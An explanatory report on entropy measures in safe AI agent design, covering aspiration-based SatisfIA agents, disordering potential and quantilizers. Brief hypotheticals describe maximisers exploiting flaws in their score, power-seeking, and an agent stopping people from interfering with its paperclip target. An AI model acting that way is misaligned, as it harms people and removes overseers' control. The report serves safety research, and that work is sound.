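# Random actions and disordered outcomes in the design of safe AI agents

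## What can be random: the agent's actions, its path and the state of the world

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as the controller of a walking robot or a program that plays a video game. The agent may choose its actions at random, and the world may end up in a state that nobody could have predicted. These often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, an agent may choose at random among actions that all have the same effect, while one that never chooses at random can still tip over a jar of marbles and scatter them unpredictably.

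People trying to make agents safe have worked on both random actions and disordered outcomes. Some add chance to the agent's choices, because an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action tends to find whatever mistakes the scoring contains. Some penalise actions with unpredictable consequences. Others reward agents for spreading their time over many situations, hoping they will learn more than one way to do their job. Nearly all of them measure the result with entropy, which causes confusion because different papers may measure the entropy of different things. In a review of the field, *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Taricco (2026) writes that the entropies of actions, of whole paths and of visited states are mathematically related "but they are not interchangeable".

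### The model and the unit

The standard model of an agent is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and the probabilities P(s'|s,a) that the world moves next to state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the world got there. Most versions add a reward, a number the agent receives at each step. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can.

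An agent's policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s. A policy is deterministic if the agent always takes the same action in the same state. A world is deterministic if every action in every state has only one possible result. All randomness in the agent's choices is therefore described by π, and all randomness in the results of its actions by the transition function P.

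Shannon entropy measures how uncertain a random quantity is. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, eight have 3, and a certain outcome has none. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after one learns Y. Only the probabilities enter the formula. Whether the outcomes are pleasant or disastrous, or nearly identical to each other, makes no difference to the number.

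### One entropy for actions, several for outcomes

Action entropy, or policy entropy, is H(A|s), the entropy of the agent's action A in a given state s. Most training methods handle it directly. In the usual scheme, which Taricco sets out, the agent maximises reward plus α times action entropy, summed over the run with later steps counting for less. A large value of α, called the temperature, makes the agent spread its choices. As α approaches zero, the agent returns to plain reward maximisation.

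"Outcome entropy" has no such settled meaning. It is an umbrella over several measures of how unpredictable or spread out the resulting states are.

Trajectory entropy is the uncertainty, before the run begins, about which sequence of states will follow. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) computes it by multiplying the uncertainty about the next state in each state by the expected number of visits to that state, then adding up the results. One of the paper's examples shows how much trajectory entropy can differ from action entropy. At each step, an agent either stays in its current state or leaves permanently, with probability δ of leaving. If δ is one half, each choice has 1 bit of entropy and the path has 2 bits. If δ is one hundredth, each choice has only 0.08 bits, but the path has about 8 because it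 is very uncertain when the agent will leave. Trajectory entropy grows without limit as δ approaches zero, but at δ = 0 the agent never leaves and the trajectory entropy is zero.

Definitions of a trajectory differ on whether it includes the actions. Savas and colleagues count only states. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, count both states and actions, so pressing one of two buttons that open the same door gives a different trajectory from pressing the other. Under this definition, they prove that an agent in a deterministic world maximises trajectory entropy by choosing uniformly among its actions. This result does not hold when only states count. Savas and colleagues describe a small process with three possible paths, where one action at the start leads to a further fork and the other leads straight to an end. Choosing uniformly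 at each fork gives the paths probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for an entropy of 1.5 bits. The best policy takes the forking action with probability 2/3, which makes all three paths equally likely and raises the entropy to 1.58 bits. Counting only states is better when the question is what happens to the world, and in this report trajectory entropy means the entropy of the state sequence unless stated otherwise.

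Entropy rate is trajectory entropy per time step in the long run. It is useful because trajectory entropy usually grows with the length of the run. For example, an agent that tosses a fair coin each minute to decide which of two rooms to be in builds up 60 bits of trajectory entropy in an hour, but its entropy rate is 1 bit per step. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) defines a predictable robot as one with a low entropy rate.

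State-visitation entropy, often called state entropy, is the entropy of the shares of time an agent spends in each state. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) proposed that an agent with no reward could usefully learn a policy that maximizes this entropy by covering the states as evenly as possible.

Disordering potential is the largest trajectory entropy that an agent could bring about from a given state. Savas and colleagues study nearly the same quantity under the name of the maximum entropy of a Markov decision process. They show that it can be infinite, or that the entropy can be finite for each fixed policy but have no upper limit across policies, as in the example of the agent that may leave. It stays finite if the run has a fixed end. Disordering potential depends on the agent's situation, not on how it behaves. An agent that sits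 still next to a control panel with a thousand live switches has zero trajectory entropy but a large disordering potential, which is why some designers of cautious agents use the potential as a safety criterion.

None of these has to match the everyday sense of disorder. If a robot empties every drawer onto the floor and every sock lands in exactly the same spot each time, the room is a mess but the entropy of the result is zero. A robot that puts ten books neatly on a shelf in a random order leaves the room tidy, but the result has almost 22 bits of entropy because there are about 3.6 million possible orders. Entropy and mess are loosely connected, because a room has far more messy arrangements than tidy ones, and a robot that moves things about blindly will mostly produce mess. A designer who penalises entropy to prevent mess is relying on that connection. The entropy also depends on what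 the model counts as a state. If it records only "books on shelf", the result in the second example has zero entropy.

### How much of the agent's randomness reaches the world

For a single step there is an exact relation between action entropy and outcome entropy. Let the agent be in state s, let A be its action and S' the next state. The joint uncertainty about A and S' splits in two ways, depending on which of them one learns first:

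H(A,S'|s) = H(A|s) + H(S'|s,A)

H(A,S'|s) = H(S'|s) + H(A|s,S')

The two right-hand sides are equal, so

H(S'|s) = H(A|s) + H(S'|s,A) − H(A|s,S').

The entropy of the next state equals the entropy of the action, plus the entropy from the world's own noise, minus the uncertainty about the action that remains after an observer sees the next state.

For example, an agent may face a panel with four buttons, where two open the left room and two open the right. The agent presses one at random, each with probability 1/4, so the action entropy is 2 bits. The world adds no noise, because each button always opens the same room. Someone who sees the left room open can't tell which of its two buttons the agent pressed, and the same is true of the right room, so 1 bit of the action entropy doesn't carry over to the next state. The next state has 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 bit of entropy.

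Another agent always presses the same button, which puts the world into one of eight equally likely states. Its action entropy is zero, the noise is 3 bits, and no action randomness is lost, so the entropy of the world's final state is 0 + 3 − 0 = 3 bits. The world ends up less predictable than it did with the agent that acted at random.

*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) derives the relation while studying exploration. It splits the contribution of a single action into the noise that follows the action and a KL divergence, which measures how far the probability distribution of next states under that action departs from the distribution under the whole policy. Averaged over the agent's actions, the divergence equals H(A|s) − H(A|s,S'), the part of the action randomness that reaches the next state. The paper calls the divergence "action redundancy",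 a misleading name because the divergence is small when actions are redundant. The table below shows the paper's standard example, in which two of three actions lead to the same state, along with some other cases. All values are in bits.

| One-step set-up | Action entropy | World's noise | Action randomness without trace | Next-state entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions, two with the same result, each taken with probability 1/3 | 1.58 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
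| The same three, with probabilities 1/4 and 1/4 for the redundant pair and 1/2 for the other | 1.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Coin toss between two buttons, each of which opens its own room nine times in ten and the other room otherwise | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Coin toss between the scattering button and a button that leads to one fixed ninth state | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0 | 2.50 |

In the first two rows, a slightly less random agent produces a slightly more random next state. Baram and colleagues want this because their goal is exploration, and they regard randomness that doesn't affect the next state as waste. The last row is harder to reconcile with the view that action entropy is a source of disorder. Its agent has 1 bit more action entropy than an agent that always presses the scattering button, but half a bit less outcome entropy, because it chooses by coin flip and so presses the quiet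 button half of the time.

For fixed action probabilities, the action randomness that reaches the next state is between zero and the action entropy. The uncertainty of the next state is therefore at least the average noise of the actions in the mix, and exceeds that noise by at most the action entropy. If the policy has no memory, trajectory entropy over a whole run is the expected sum of these one-step uncertainties.

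Randomness in an agent's actions can protect against a bad action only if it changes what happens at least some of the time. A designer can make an agent's actions very random and still keep the world orderly by confining the randomness to actions with the same effect. But then every action the agent might have taken leads to the same distribution of next states, so the randomness cannot steer the world away from anything bad.

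### The tour of every room

Different measures of outcome entropy can also give different values for the same behavior. For example, an agent might always walk clockwise to the next room in a ring of eight, through doors that always work. Anyone who knows the policy can write down the whole route in advance, so the trajectory entropy and the entropy rate are both zero. But the agent spends one eighth of each lap in each room, so its state-visitation entropy is 3 bits, the highest possible for eight rooms.

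An agent that visits eight different rooms in a fixed order, one per step, has a trajectory entropy of zero and a state-visitation entropy of 3 bits. If it is replaced with an agent that stays within two neighbouring rooms and tosses a fair coin at each step to decide which one to be in next, trajectory entropy over eight steps rises to 8 bits and state-visitation entropy falls to 1 bit. "Outcome entropy" could mean either measure, so it would be correct to report that it rose or that it fell.

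Some of the trouble comes from the order of two operations, averaging over time and taking the entropy. Hazan and colleagues average first: they pool the agent's locations over the run, with a discount that gives early steps somewhat more weight, and take the entropy of the pool. Tiapkin and colleagues take the entropy at each step and add the results. They point out that, in general, the entropy of the average is at least as large as the average of the entropies. The tour is the most extreme case, because the agent is in one known room at every step, so the second method gives zero bits while the first gives 3. Only the pooled version of state-visitation entropy matches the ordinary idea of coverage.

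The disagreement also appears in agents that were not built to demonstrate it. An agent that maximises trajectory entropy in a deterministic corridor moves at random, and after twenty steps it is typically only four or five places from where it started. Tiapkin and colleagues compared policies on a chain of 31 states, with runs of 20 steps and a one-in-ten chance of slipping the wrong way. The policy that was best for trajectory entropy spread its visits less than the policy that was best for visitation entropy.

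### Dice in training, dice in use

Designers usually add action entropy to the training objective to help the agent learn. An agent that tries several actions finds out what they do, and Taricco lists exploration and smoother improvement of the policy as the main purposes. After training, the designer can keep the randomness or remove it, commonly by running the mode policy, which always takes the action that the trained policy rates most likely. For example, a trained policy that takes one corridor six times in ten and another four times in ten has an action entropy of 0.97 bits. The mode policy always takes the first corridor, so its action entropy is zero.

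Randomness during training can still affect the mode policy. An agent that sometimes stumbled at random during training, and lost reward each time it stumbled near a ledge, may have learned to walk well away from ledges, and it will keep doing so after the stumbling stops. If such an agent does well as a mode policy, that is evidence that randomness helps in training, but not that it helps in use. Other agents do need randomness in use. Savas and colleagues have in mind robots that need to hide their route for security reasons, and such a robot must choose at random at every stage as it works, without committing to a path in advance.

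The word "temperature" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. It can refer to the training weight α, or to a setting that flattens or sharpens a trained model's choice distribution during use, without further training.

### Within one run and across many

An agent's behavior can vary greatly between runs but hardly at all within a run. Hazan and colleagues have the agent draw one policy from a collection at the start of each run and follow it to the end. If one policy always stays in the left half of a building and another always stays in the right half, the pooled records of many runs show even coverage, though each run covers only half the building.

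*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) bases its argument on a similar case. An agent starts between two rooms with just enough steps to explore both. It explores one, returns to the middle, and chooses again. A memoryless agent does not know which room it has already seen, so the best it can do is toss a coin both times. With a fair coin, it sees both rooms in half of its runs, only the left room in a quarter, and only the right room in a quarter. Averaged over many runs, its time divides evenly between the rooms, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, but the average entropy within a run is only half a bit. An agent that remembers can go left first and then right, which gives 1 bit in every run with no randomness in its actions.

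Mutti and colleagues prove that this holds generally. For coverage within a single run, a deterministic policy with memory can always match the best possible policy, but memoryless policies in general cannot. However, finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for all large problems. This may be partly why so much of the field works with the average over infinitely many runs, where memory brings no advantage.

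Which kind of variation matters depends on whom it affects. The owner of a single household robot gets one run at a time and doesn't benefit from other copies taking different paths, whereas the operator of a thousand delivery robots cares whether they all fail at the same kerb.

### Safe, robust, predictable

Safety means that harm is rare and small, and someone has to specify which states count as harm. No measure of entropy is enough to identify those states. For example, a policy that always drives a forklift along the same path into a wall has zero trajectory entropy, even though it causes harm every time.

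Robustness means that performance or safety holds up when something differs from training. The difference may be in the environment, such as a new obstacle, in the reward, or in the actions, as when a motor slips and makes a movement the policy did not choose. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual formal definition, which scores a policy by its worst expected reward over a set of possible environments and rewards. A policy can be robust to one of these changes but not to another, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the change.

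An agent is predictable if an observer who knows its policy and how the world works can forecast its path. This means that its trajectory entropy is low, or that its entropy rate is low for long runs. Real observers know less, so a visitor who has never seen the clockwise agent will be surprised by its first few turns, even though its trajectory entropy is zero.

The ring of eight rooms is enough to distinguish the three. If somebody locks one of the doors, the clockwise agent gets stuck there, whereas an agent that tosses a coin between clockwise and anticlockwise will eventually reach every room by going the other way. The coin-tosser is less predictable and more robust to locked doors. If one room has an open lift shaft, the clockwise agent walks into it at a time anyone could have predicted.

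## Agents that choose at random among adequate actions and avoid the power to cause disorder

Designers can keep an agent from exploiting mistakes in its score by not asking it for the highest score. SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that instead receive a target, which the project calls an aspiration. An example is to keep global warming between zero and two degrees. Usually many courses of action meet a target but very few reach a maximum, so the agent still has some choice about how to act.

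The team uses that freedom to have the agent choose partly at random among adequate actions, which raises its action entropy. The agent also tends to avoid situations from which it could make the world very unpredictable, which keeps its disordering potential low.

### Hitting a target on average

*Formal framework, basic algorithm*, a post in the project's series on aspiration-based designs, describes the simplest version, which tracks one quantity, such as the number of apples in a household. The agent's model of its task is a Markov decision process without a reward. Each step changes the quantity, and the agent has to make the expected total of these changes equal a target E. A "satisficer" only has to reach at least E, so it would still be free to maximise.

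Before it acts, the agent works backwards from the end of the task and computes the lowest and highest expected total that it could still reach from every state and after every action. Then it repeats these steps:

1. For each action, it computes the target it would pursue after taking that action. This is the current target if it lies within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
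2. It picks an under-achieving action, whose target E− is no higher than the current target E, and an over-achieving action, whose target E+ is no lower.
3. It computes the mixing probability p = (E − E−)/(E+ − E−). If the two targets are equal, any p will do.
4. It takes the over-achieving action with probability p and the under-achieving one otherwise.
5. It observes the next state and passes the target on. If the action's target lay a quarter of the way up the action's range, the new target lies a quarter of the way up the new state's range.

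In the post's example, an agent at home has a target of 2.5 apples. It can stay there, walk to the market, or take a bus. Walking always gets it there before closing time, while the bus does so two times in three. At the market it can buy three apples or six. The expected number of apples can therefore be anywhere from 3 to 6 if it walks and from 2 to 4 if it takes the bus, but is 0 if it stays at home.

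Suppose the agent picks staying at home and walking as its two candidates. The target of 2.5 is below the range for walking, so walking gets a target of 3, and the probability of walking, p, is 2.5/3, or 5/6. The agent rolls a die and walks five times in six. It buys three apples when it walks, so it buys 2.5 on average.

Suppose the agent instead picks the bus as the over-achieving action. The target is already within the bus's range, so p = 1 and the agent takes the bus for certain. If it reaches the market, its new target is 3.75 apples, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, so it buys six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. If the bus is late, it comes home with nothing. The average is again 2.5 apples.

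The plan with the random first action has the more orderly outcome, because its result is more predictable. The agent that rolls a die at home brings back either three apples or none, and the number of apples has an entropy of 0.65 bits. The agent that goes straight to the bus brings back none, three or six with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which is 1.46 bits.

The post proves that the expected total equals the target if the model predicts the world correctly and the target lies within the starting range. The proof works backwards from the final states, where nothing remains to collect. In any earlier state, p makes the average of the two actions' targets equal to the current target. Passing the target on to the next state also preserves the average, because the agent uses the same fraction of the range in every possible next state, and averaging over those states gives that fraction of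 the action's range.

This guarantee does not rule out terrible behaviour. In the post's example, an agent with the task of restoring the pre-industrial climate could toss a weighted coin to decide whether to cause an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, and the expected temperature would be exactly right. Any safety has to come from the choice of candidate actions in the second step, which the guarantee barely constrains.

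*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The target is then a set, such as "ten apples or oranges in total, for at most one euro each". The agent picks one candidate freely from all its actions, along with several others that can pull the average back towards the target. It gives the freely picked candidate the largest probability that still meets the target. With a single quantity, the agent mixes a freely chosen action with one that counteracts it.

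### Why the choice stays random

Dima and colleagues advise against removing the randomness by scoring every adequate action for safety and always taking the safest. They regard random choice among adequate actions as a safety measure in itself, because "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". The action that maximises a score is special because of how it was chosen. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the better actions within ordinary behaviour, use the same idea.

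The argument applies to safety scores as well. An agent that strictly minimises a sum of safety scores is maximising again, and the sum may leave out something important. The paper therefore proposes a soft choice rule, under which the agent draws action a with probability

P(a) ∝ exp(−β Σ αⱼ gⱼ(a)).

Here gⱼ(a) are the safety scores, which are high for dangerous actions, αⱼ are their weights, and β sets how much the scores matter. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely. As β grows, the agent gets closer to always choosing the action with the lowest weighted score. The parameter β is the inverse of a temperature that is set during use, not in training.

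Nobody knows how large β should be. The team suggests setting it so that the odds between the most likely and the least likely action have a fixed value, say 100 to 1. This keeps the agent random whatever units the scores use, but the odds are then the same whether the worst action would spill some tea or burn down the house. The team also considers first keeping only the actions whose score lies in the lowest tenth of the range, then choosing softly among those. That would exclude the fire, as long as some score is high for fires.

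### Fourteen apples in a week

A sensible-looking score can produce the behaviour it was meant to prevent. In the team's example, an agent must come home within a week with fourteen apples. On each of the seven days, it can harvest or eat up to six apples. The team wanted it to avoid extreme actions and tried scores based only on the next step.

One score is high when the target lies near the edge of the range the agent could still achieve after the action. If the agent harvests *a* apples on the first day, it can finish anywhere between *a* − 36 and *a* + 36, so the middle of the range is *a*. The score is lowest when *a* is as close as possible to the target of fourteen, which means harvesting six apples, the most the agent can harvest that day.

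Another score is high when the action itself is extreme. Doing nothing scores lowest, so the agent does nothing for four days. On the fifth day it has to start harvesting or it can no longer get fourteen apples, and it harvests the maximum on the last two days of the week. The table also shows the results of two ways of adding the scores.

| What the agent minimises | Apples harvested on days 1 to 7 |
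|---|---|
| Closeness of the target to the edge of the range | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Extremity of the action | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum of both, as raw squared distances | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more apple on some later day |
| Sum of both, each scaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, then 4 and 5 in either order |

The team gives the third row as evidence that adding the scores doesn't help. But its own definitions scale each score to between 0 and 1, and adding the scaled scores produces the fourth row, where the agent never harvests six. This looks more like luck than a solution, since nobody chose the scaling for that purpose. The team blames the failures on the one-step scores, which don't account for what the agent will do later. That explanation fits the first two rows well.

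### Counting the futures an agent could cause

Dima and colleagues' main example of a score that looks further ahead is disordering potential, the largest trajectory entropy the agent could cause. They want to keep the agent out of states from which an internal failure or a deliberate attempt could make the future very unpredictable. They connect this with fail-safe engineering and, more loosely, with the worry that agents will seek power. Other researchers reward agents for keeping many futures open, which is close to what this score penalises.

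The computation again runs backwards from the end. Let H(s) be the disordering potential of state s, with H = 0 in a final state. If the agent takes action a, the uncertainty that follows is

H(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) [−ln P(s'|s,a) + H(s')],

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The first term is the surprise of the next state and the second is the disorder that the agent could still cause from there.

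An agent that tried to cause as much disorder as possible would choose its action probabilities p(a) to maximise

Σ p(a) [H(s,a) − ln p(a)],

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivatives to zero with a Lagrange multiplier λ gives H(s,a) − ln p(a) − 1 = λ for every action. The expression in square brackets therefore has the same value for all actions, which means that p(a) is proportional to exp H(s,a). If Z is the sum of exp H(s,a) over all actions, then p(a) = exp H(s,a)/Z, and each bracket equals ln Z. The result is

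H(s) = ln Σ exp H(s,a).

Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Taking the exponential of both sides makes the formula easier to read, because the exponential of an entropy is an effective number of equally likely futures. The formula then adds up the effective number of futures that each action makes possible.

For example, a state with four levers, each leading to a different end state, has four futures and scores ln 4 nats, or 2 bits. A state with one action that has a certain outcome and one button with eight equally likely outcomes has 1 + 8 futures and scores ln 9 nats, or 3.17 bits. The most disordering policy presses the button eight times in nine, which makes all nine end states equally likely.

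An agent might have to choose between three rooms where it could finish its task equally well. One room is quiet and has only one possible future, another contains the four levers, and the last contains the sure action and the button. If disordering potential is the only safety score, with a weight of 1, the soft choice rule gives these results:

| β | Quiet room | Four levers | Sure action and button | Action entropy (bits) | Average disordering potential (bits) |
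|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.58 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 73% | 18% | 8% | 1.07 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.13 | 0.04 |

At β = 1, an action's weight is one divided by the number of futures it opens, the inverse of its weight under the disordering policy. Raising β makes the agent safer by this measure but removes most of the randomness that the team wanted to keep. In this example the designer can't have much of both safety and randomness, because only one of the three rooms is quiet. With fifty equally quiet rooms, the agent could choose very randomly and still have almost no power to cause disorder.

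### The formula also counts the agent's own dice

Dima and colleagues define disordering potential as the entropy of the sequence of states, but the recursion computes the entropy of states and actions together, because the term −ln p(a) adds the uncertainty about the agent's action at every step.

The two agree in the examples above, because only one action leads to each end state. They differ when different actions have the same effect. Two buttons that open the same door give a score of ln 2, even though the state path is certain because the door opens whichever button the agent presses.

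The mistake can only make the score too high, but it can still make the agent less safe. The soft choice rule compares actions with each other, so exaggerating the danger of one makes the agent more likely to choose another. For example, one room might have twenty buttons that all ring the same bell, and another might have eight levers that each flood a different part of the building. The recursion gives the bell room a score of ln 20 and the flood room a score of ln 8. At β = 1, an agent choosing between them goes to the flood room five times in seven. If the score counted only states, the bell room would score zero, and the agent would go to the flood room one time in nine.

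The paper's formal model makes the problem worse, because every state before the end has the same set of actions. In a deterministic world where all runs have the same length, the recursion gives every state with k steps left a score of k times the logarithm of the number of actions, whatever those actions do. A control panel with a thousand live switches then gets the same score as one with a thousand disconnected switches. This fits the earlier result of Tiapkin and colleagues on choosing uniformly in a deterministic world. The recursion can give different scores to states with the same number of steps left only if the world is noisy or some runs end earlier than others.

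In a deterministic world, the designer can easily fix this by adding up the futures of the distinct next states instead of the actions. In a noisy world, where two actions may have partly overlapping results, the designer has to maximise the entropy of the next state plus the expected disordering potential after it. That problem generally has no formula as simple as the logarithm of a sum, but it is concave in the action probabilities, so standard numerical methods can solve it.

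### Common dangers, variable totals and orderly disasters

The case for random choice depends on harmful ways of meeting a goal being rare. Even if they are, the risk accumulates. If one adequate action in a hundred is harmful at each step, an agent that chooses uniformly for a hundred steps has a 63% chance of taking at least one harmful action. The team says it added explicit safety scores because unsafe options may be too common for random choice alone to be safe.

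It responds similarly to an argument by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, that agents tend to seek power even if they only satisfice or quantilize. The team reads this as a counting argument, which assumes that the agent chooses uniformly at random among the acceptable plans. An agent that uses safety scores doesn't choose uniformly, so the argument may not apply to it. That seems right, but it means much of the protection has to come from the scores.

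Another critic pointed out that a modest target can still put an agent in conflict with people. An agent that has to make a few trillion paperclips may decide that the surest way is to stop anyone from interfering. The team replied that a safe system should refuse such a task, perhaps because a human jury has to approve its plans. The team also said it considers aspirations a possible ingredient of safety, not a complete solution. Heitzig also suggests that the target include a probability of success well below 100%, so that the agent has no reason to eliminate every risk of failure.

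Mixing actions also makes the total more variable, and some versions of the algorithm add more variability than necessary. *Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes an agent that can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and has a target of one. Under the rule in step 1, the current target of one is feasible after either action, so the agent may toss a coin on the first day, but on the second day it buys whatever brings the total to exactly one. If it instead rescaled its target to fit each action's range, it would toss a coin on both days and end with zero, one or two apples, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

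The rule in step 1 has its own drawback. If an agent takes an action whose range does not include the current target, it must behave like a maximiser or a minimiser from then on. In the shopping example, the agent that walked to the market had to buy the smallest possible number of apples.

The team could reduce the variability further by having the agent minimise it, but decided against this. Few actions may keep the total steady, especially near the end of a task, so safety scores would have little influence on which one the agent chooses. Many members also have the intuition that randomness makes an agent safer. The variation hardly matters for weekly shopping, since a household that gets too few apples one week can get more the next. It matters more for the climate, because there is only one, and the actual temperature could be far off even if the expected temperature is right.

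The hardest problem for disordering potential is that it measures disorder rather than harm. An action that reliably destroys a building and ends the task has one possible future, so it scores zero. The robot with the ten books scores highly, although no order of the books does any damage. The score may even favour destruction, because an agent with nothing left to act on can't cause much disorder. Dima and colleagues suggest using it alongside a score for how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar tasks, measured by KL divergence.

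Dima and colleagues show that the target can include limits on the probability of particular end states, which is a more direct way to rule out harms that the designer can name. A designer could ask for a 90% chance of finishing the job and at most a 0.1% chance of flooding the building. If the model is correct and the limits are feasible, the guarantee covers these limits. Limiting disordering potential would then serve as a rough precaution against harms that nobody thought to name, which seems a more reasonable use of it.

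### What the experiments covered

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether disordering potential, or the soft choice rule, makes an agent safer. The numerical work by Dima and colleagues concerns other parts of the design. They show one run in which an agent moves for ten steps on a five-by-five grid while tracking two quantities with random values on each square. The agent's target stayed within the original target set to the end. If moves on this grid never fail, the recursion for disordering potential would give every square the same score at any given step, so a run on this grid couldn't have tested the score.

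Their other experiment measured the work needed to prepare the agent. Before it can pursue a target for d quantities, the planner needs d + 1 reference policies whose expected totals surround the target. The researchers generated 1,000 random worlds for each d from one to eight, and the planner needed fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average to find them. The small number of attempts helps keep computing time down but has no bearing on safety. The code is public in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Code for ADT2024 paper* (2024).

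Earlier experiments tried to train such agents by trial and error, without giving them a model of the world. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a report on a two-month internship under Heitzig, describes promising results on a simple task where the agent repeatedly chooses between options with noisy rewards, but in small gridworlds, training was often unstable or the agent missed its target.

The report's convincing explanation is that an agent with a target needs accurate estimates of reward, whereas a maximiser only needs estimates that rank the actions correctly, even if they are all too low. Early in training, these agents with targets underestimated how much reward they would collect, so they started each run with the most rewarding actions and overshot. Later they compensated by avoiding reward towards the end of the run.

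The team then turned to planning with a known model, where this problem does not arise. Dima and colleagues mention preliminary results suggesting that learning can work for a single quantity. They add that safety scores based on entropy usually require the transition probabilities, which a learning agent would also have to estimate.

The tools for a proper test exist. One of the SatisfIA code repositories lists "messing potential", the largest trajectory entropy possible after an action, and the "behavioral entropy of the policy" as separate terms with adjustable weights. A researcher could vary one while holding the other fixed and count accidents. The project's website describes simulations in AI safety gridworlds as part of its programme but reports no results. Its series of posts, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, lists five entries but not the posts the team promised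 on test environments and disordering potential.

Later experiments with aspiration levels, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024), use them to guide exploration instead. The agent chooses actions by one rule until it finds an action whose estimated value exceeds the aspiration level, and by another rule after that. The test tasks include balancing a pole on a cart and reaching rewards that a random agent would rarely find.

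## Quantilizers, which draw at random from the better part of ordinary behaviour

Choosing at random among adequate actions is safe only if few of those actions are harmful. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random from the better actions people ordinarily take, on the grounds that people seldom cause disasters. The design limits expected harm even if nobody has worked out what the harm might be.

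### Ranking and drawing

A quantilizer needs a base distribution D, such as the probability that a person in the same situation would take each action. It also needs an estimate U(a) of each action's value, and a fraction q. It then chooses as follows:

1. It ranks the actions by U(a).
2. Starting from the best, it keeps actions until their combined probability under D reaches q. If the last one would overshoot, it keeps only part of that action's probability.
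3. It draws one of the kept actions, with probabilities proportional to what it kept.

The fraction is a share of the total probability, not of the number of actions, so a thousand bizarre actions that people almost never take make up very little of the top tenth, however high they rank. At q = 1 the agent imitates people, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximiser limited to actions people sometimes take.

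MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the design, gives the example of an AI system that has to reduce cancer rates. A maximiser might spread another deadly illness, since people who die of it don't go on to get cancer. If people almost never do such things, a quantilizer will rarely do them either.

### Why expected harm rises by a factor of at most 1/q

Step 3 divides the kept probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Then

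E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) c(a)/q = E_D[c]/q.

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. The designer doesn't need to know the harm function c, because this bound holds for every non-negative harm function.

The bound applies to a disaster if c is 1 for actions that cause it and 0 for all others, because expected harm is then the probability of the disaster. If people cause it once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in ten thousand. The probability reaches that limit if every disastrous action ranks in the top hundredth, and is zero if none do.

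Taylor also showed that no other agent that respects the same bound on harm does better by its own estimate of value. If an agent took some action a with a probability above D(a)/q, and all the harm lay in that action, the bound would fail. To respect the bound for every possible harm, an agent must therefore keep the probability of each action at or below D(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the most value under these caps by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

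Choosing q is harder. Suppose ordinary actions have an average estimated value of 5, the top tenth averages 8 and the top hundredth averages 9. If ordinary behaviour also does hidden harm worth 0.1 on average, the guaranteed value is 4.9 at q = 1, 7 at q = 0.1 and −1 at q = 0.01. But the designer sees only the estimates of 5, 8 and 9. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, argues that tightening the cut-off seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

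### Two agents with three bits each

The bound doesn't depend on how random the agent is. Suppose two agents each choose uniformly among eight actions, so both have an action entropy of 3 bits. All of the first agent's actions are harmless, but one of the second agent's burns down the warehouse. The second agent therefore starts a fire an eighth of the time.

KL divergence from a base distribution D can distinguish the two agents if D is well chosen. The KL divergence of a policy P from D is Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/D(a)]. If D is uniform over n actions, this equals log₂ n − H(P), so low KL divergence is the same as high action entropy. The example has nine actions, including starting the fire, and both agents have a KL divergence of 0.17 bits from a uniform base. But if ordinary people start the fire once in a million times and otherwise choose evenly among the harmless actions, the first agent's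 divergence from ordinary behaviour is almost zero and the second's is 2.1 bits.

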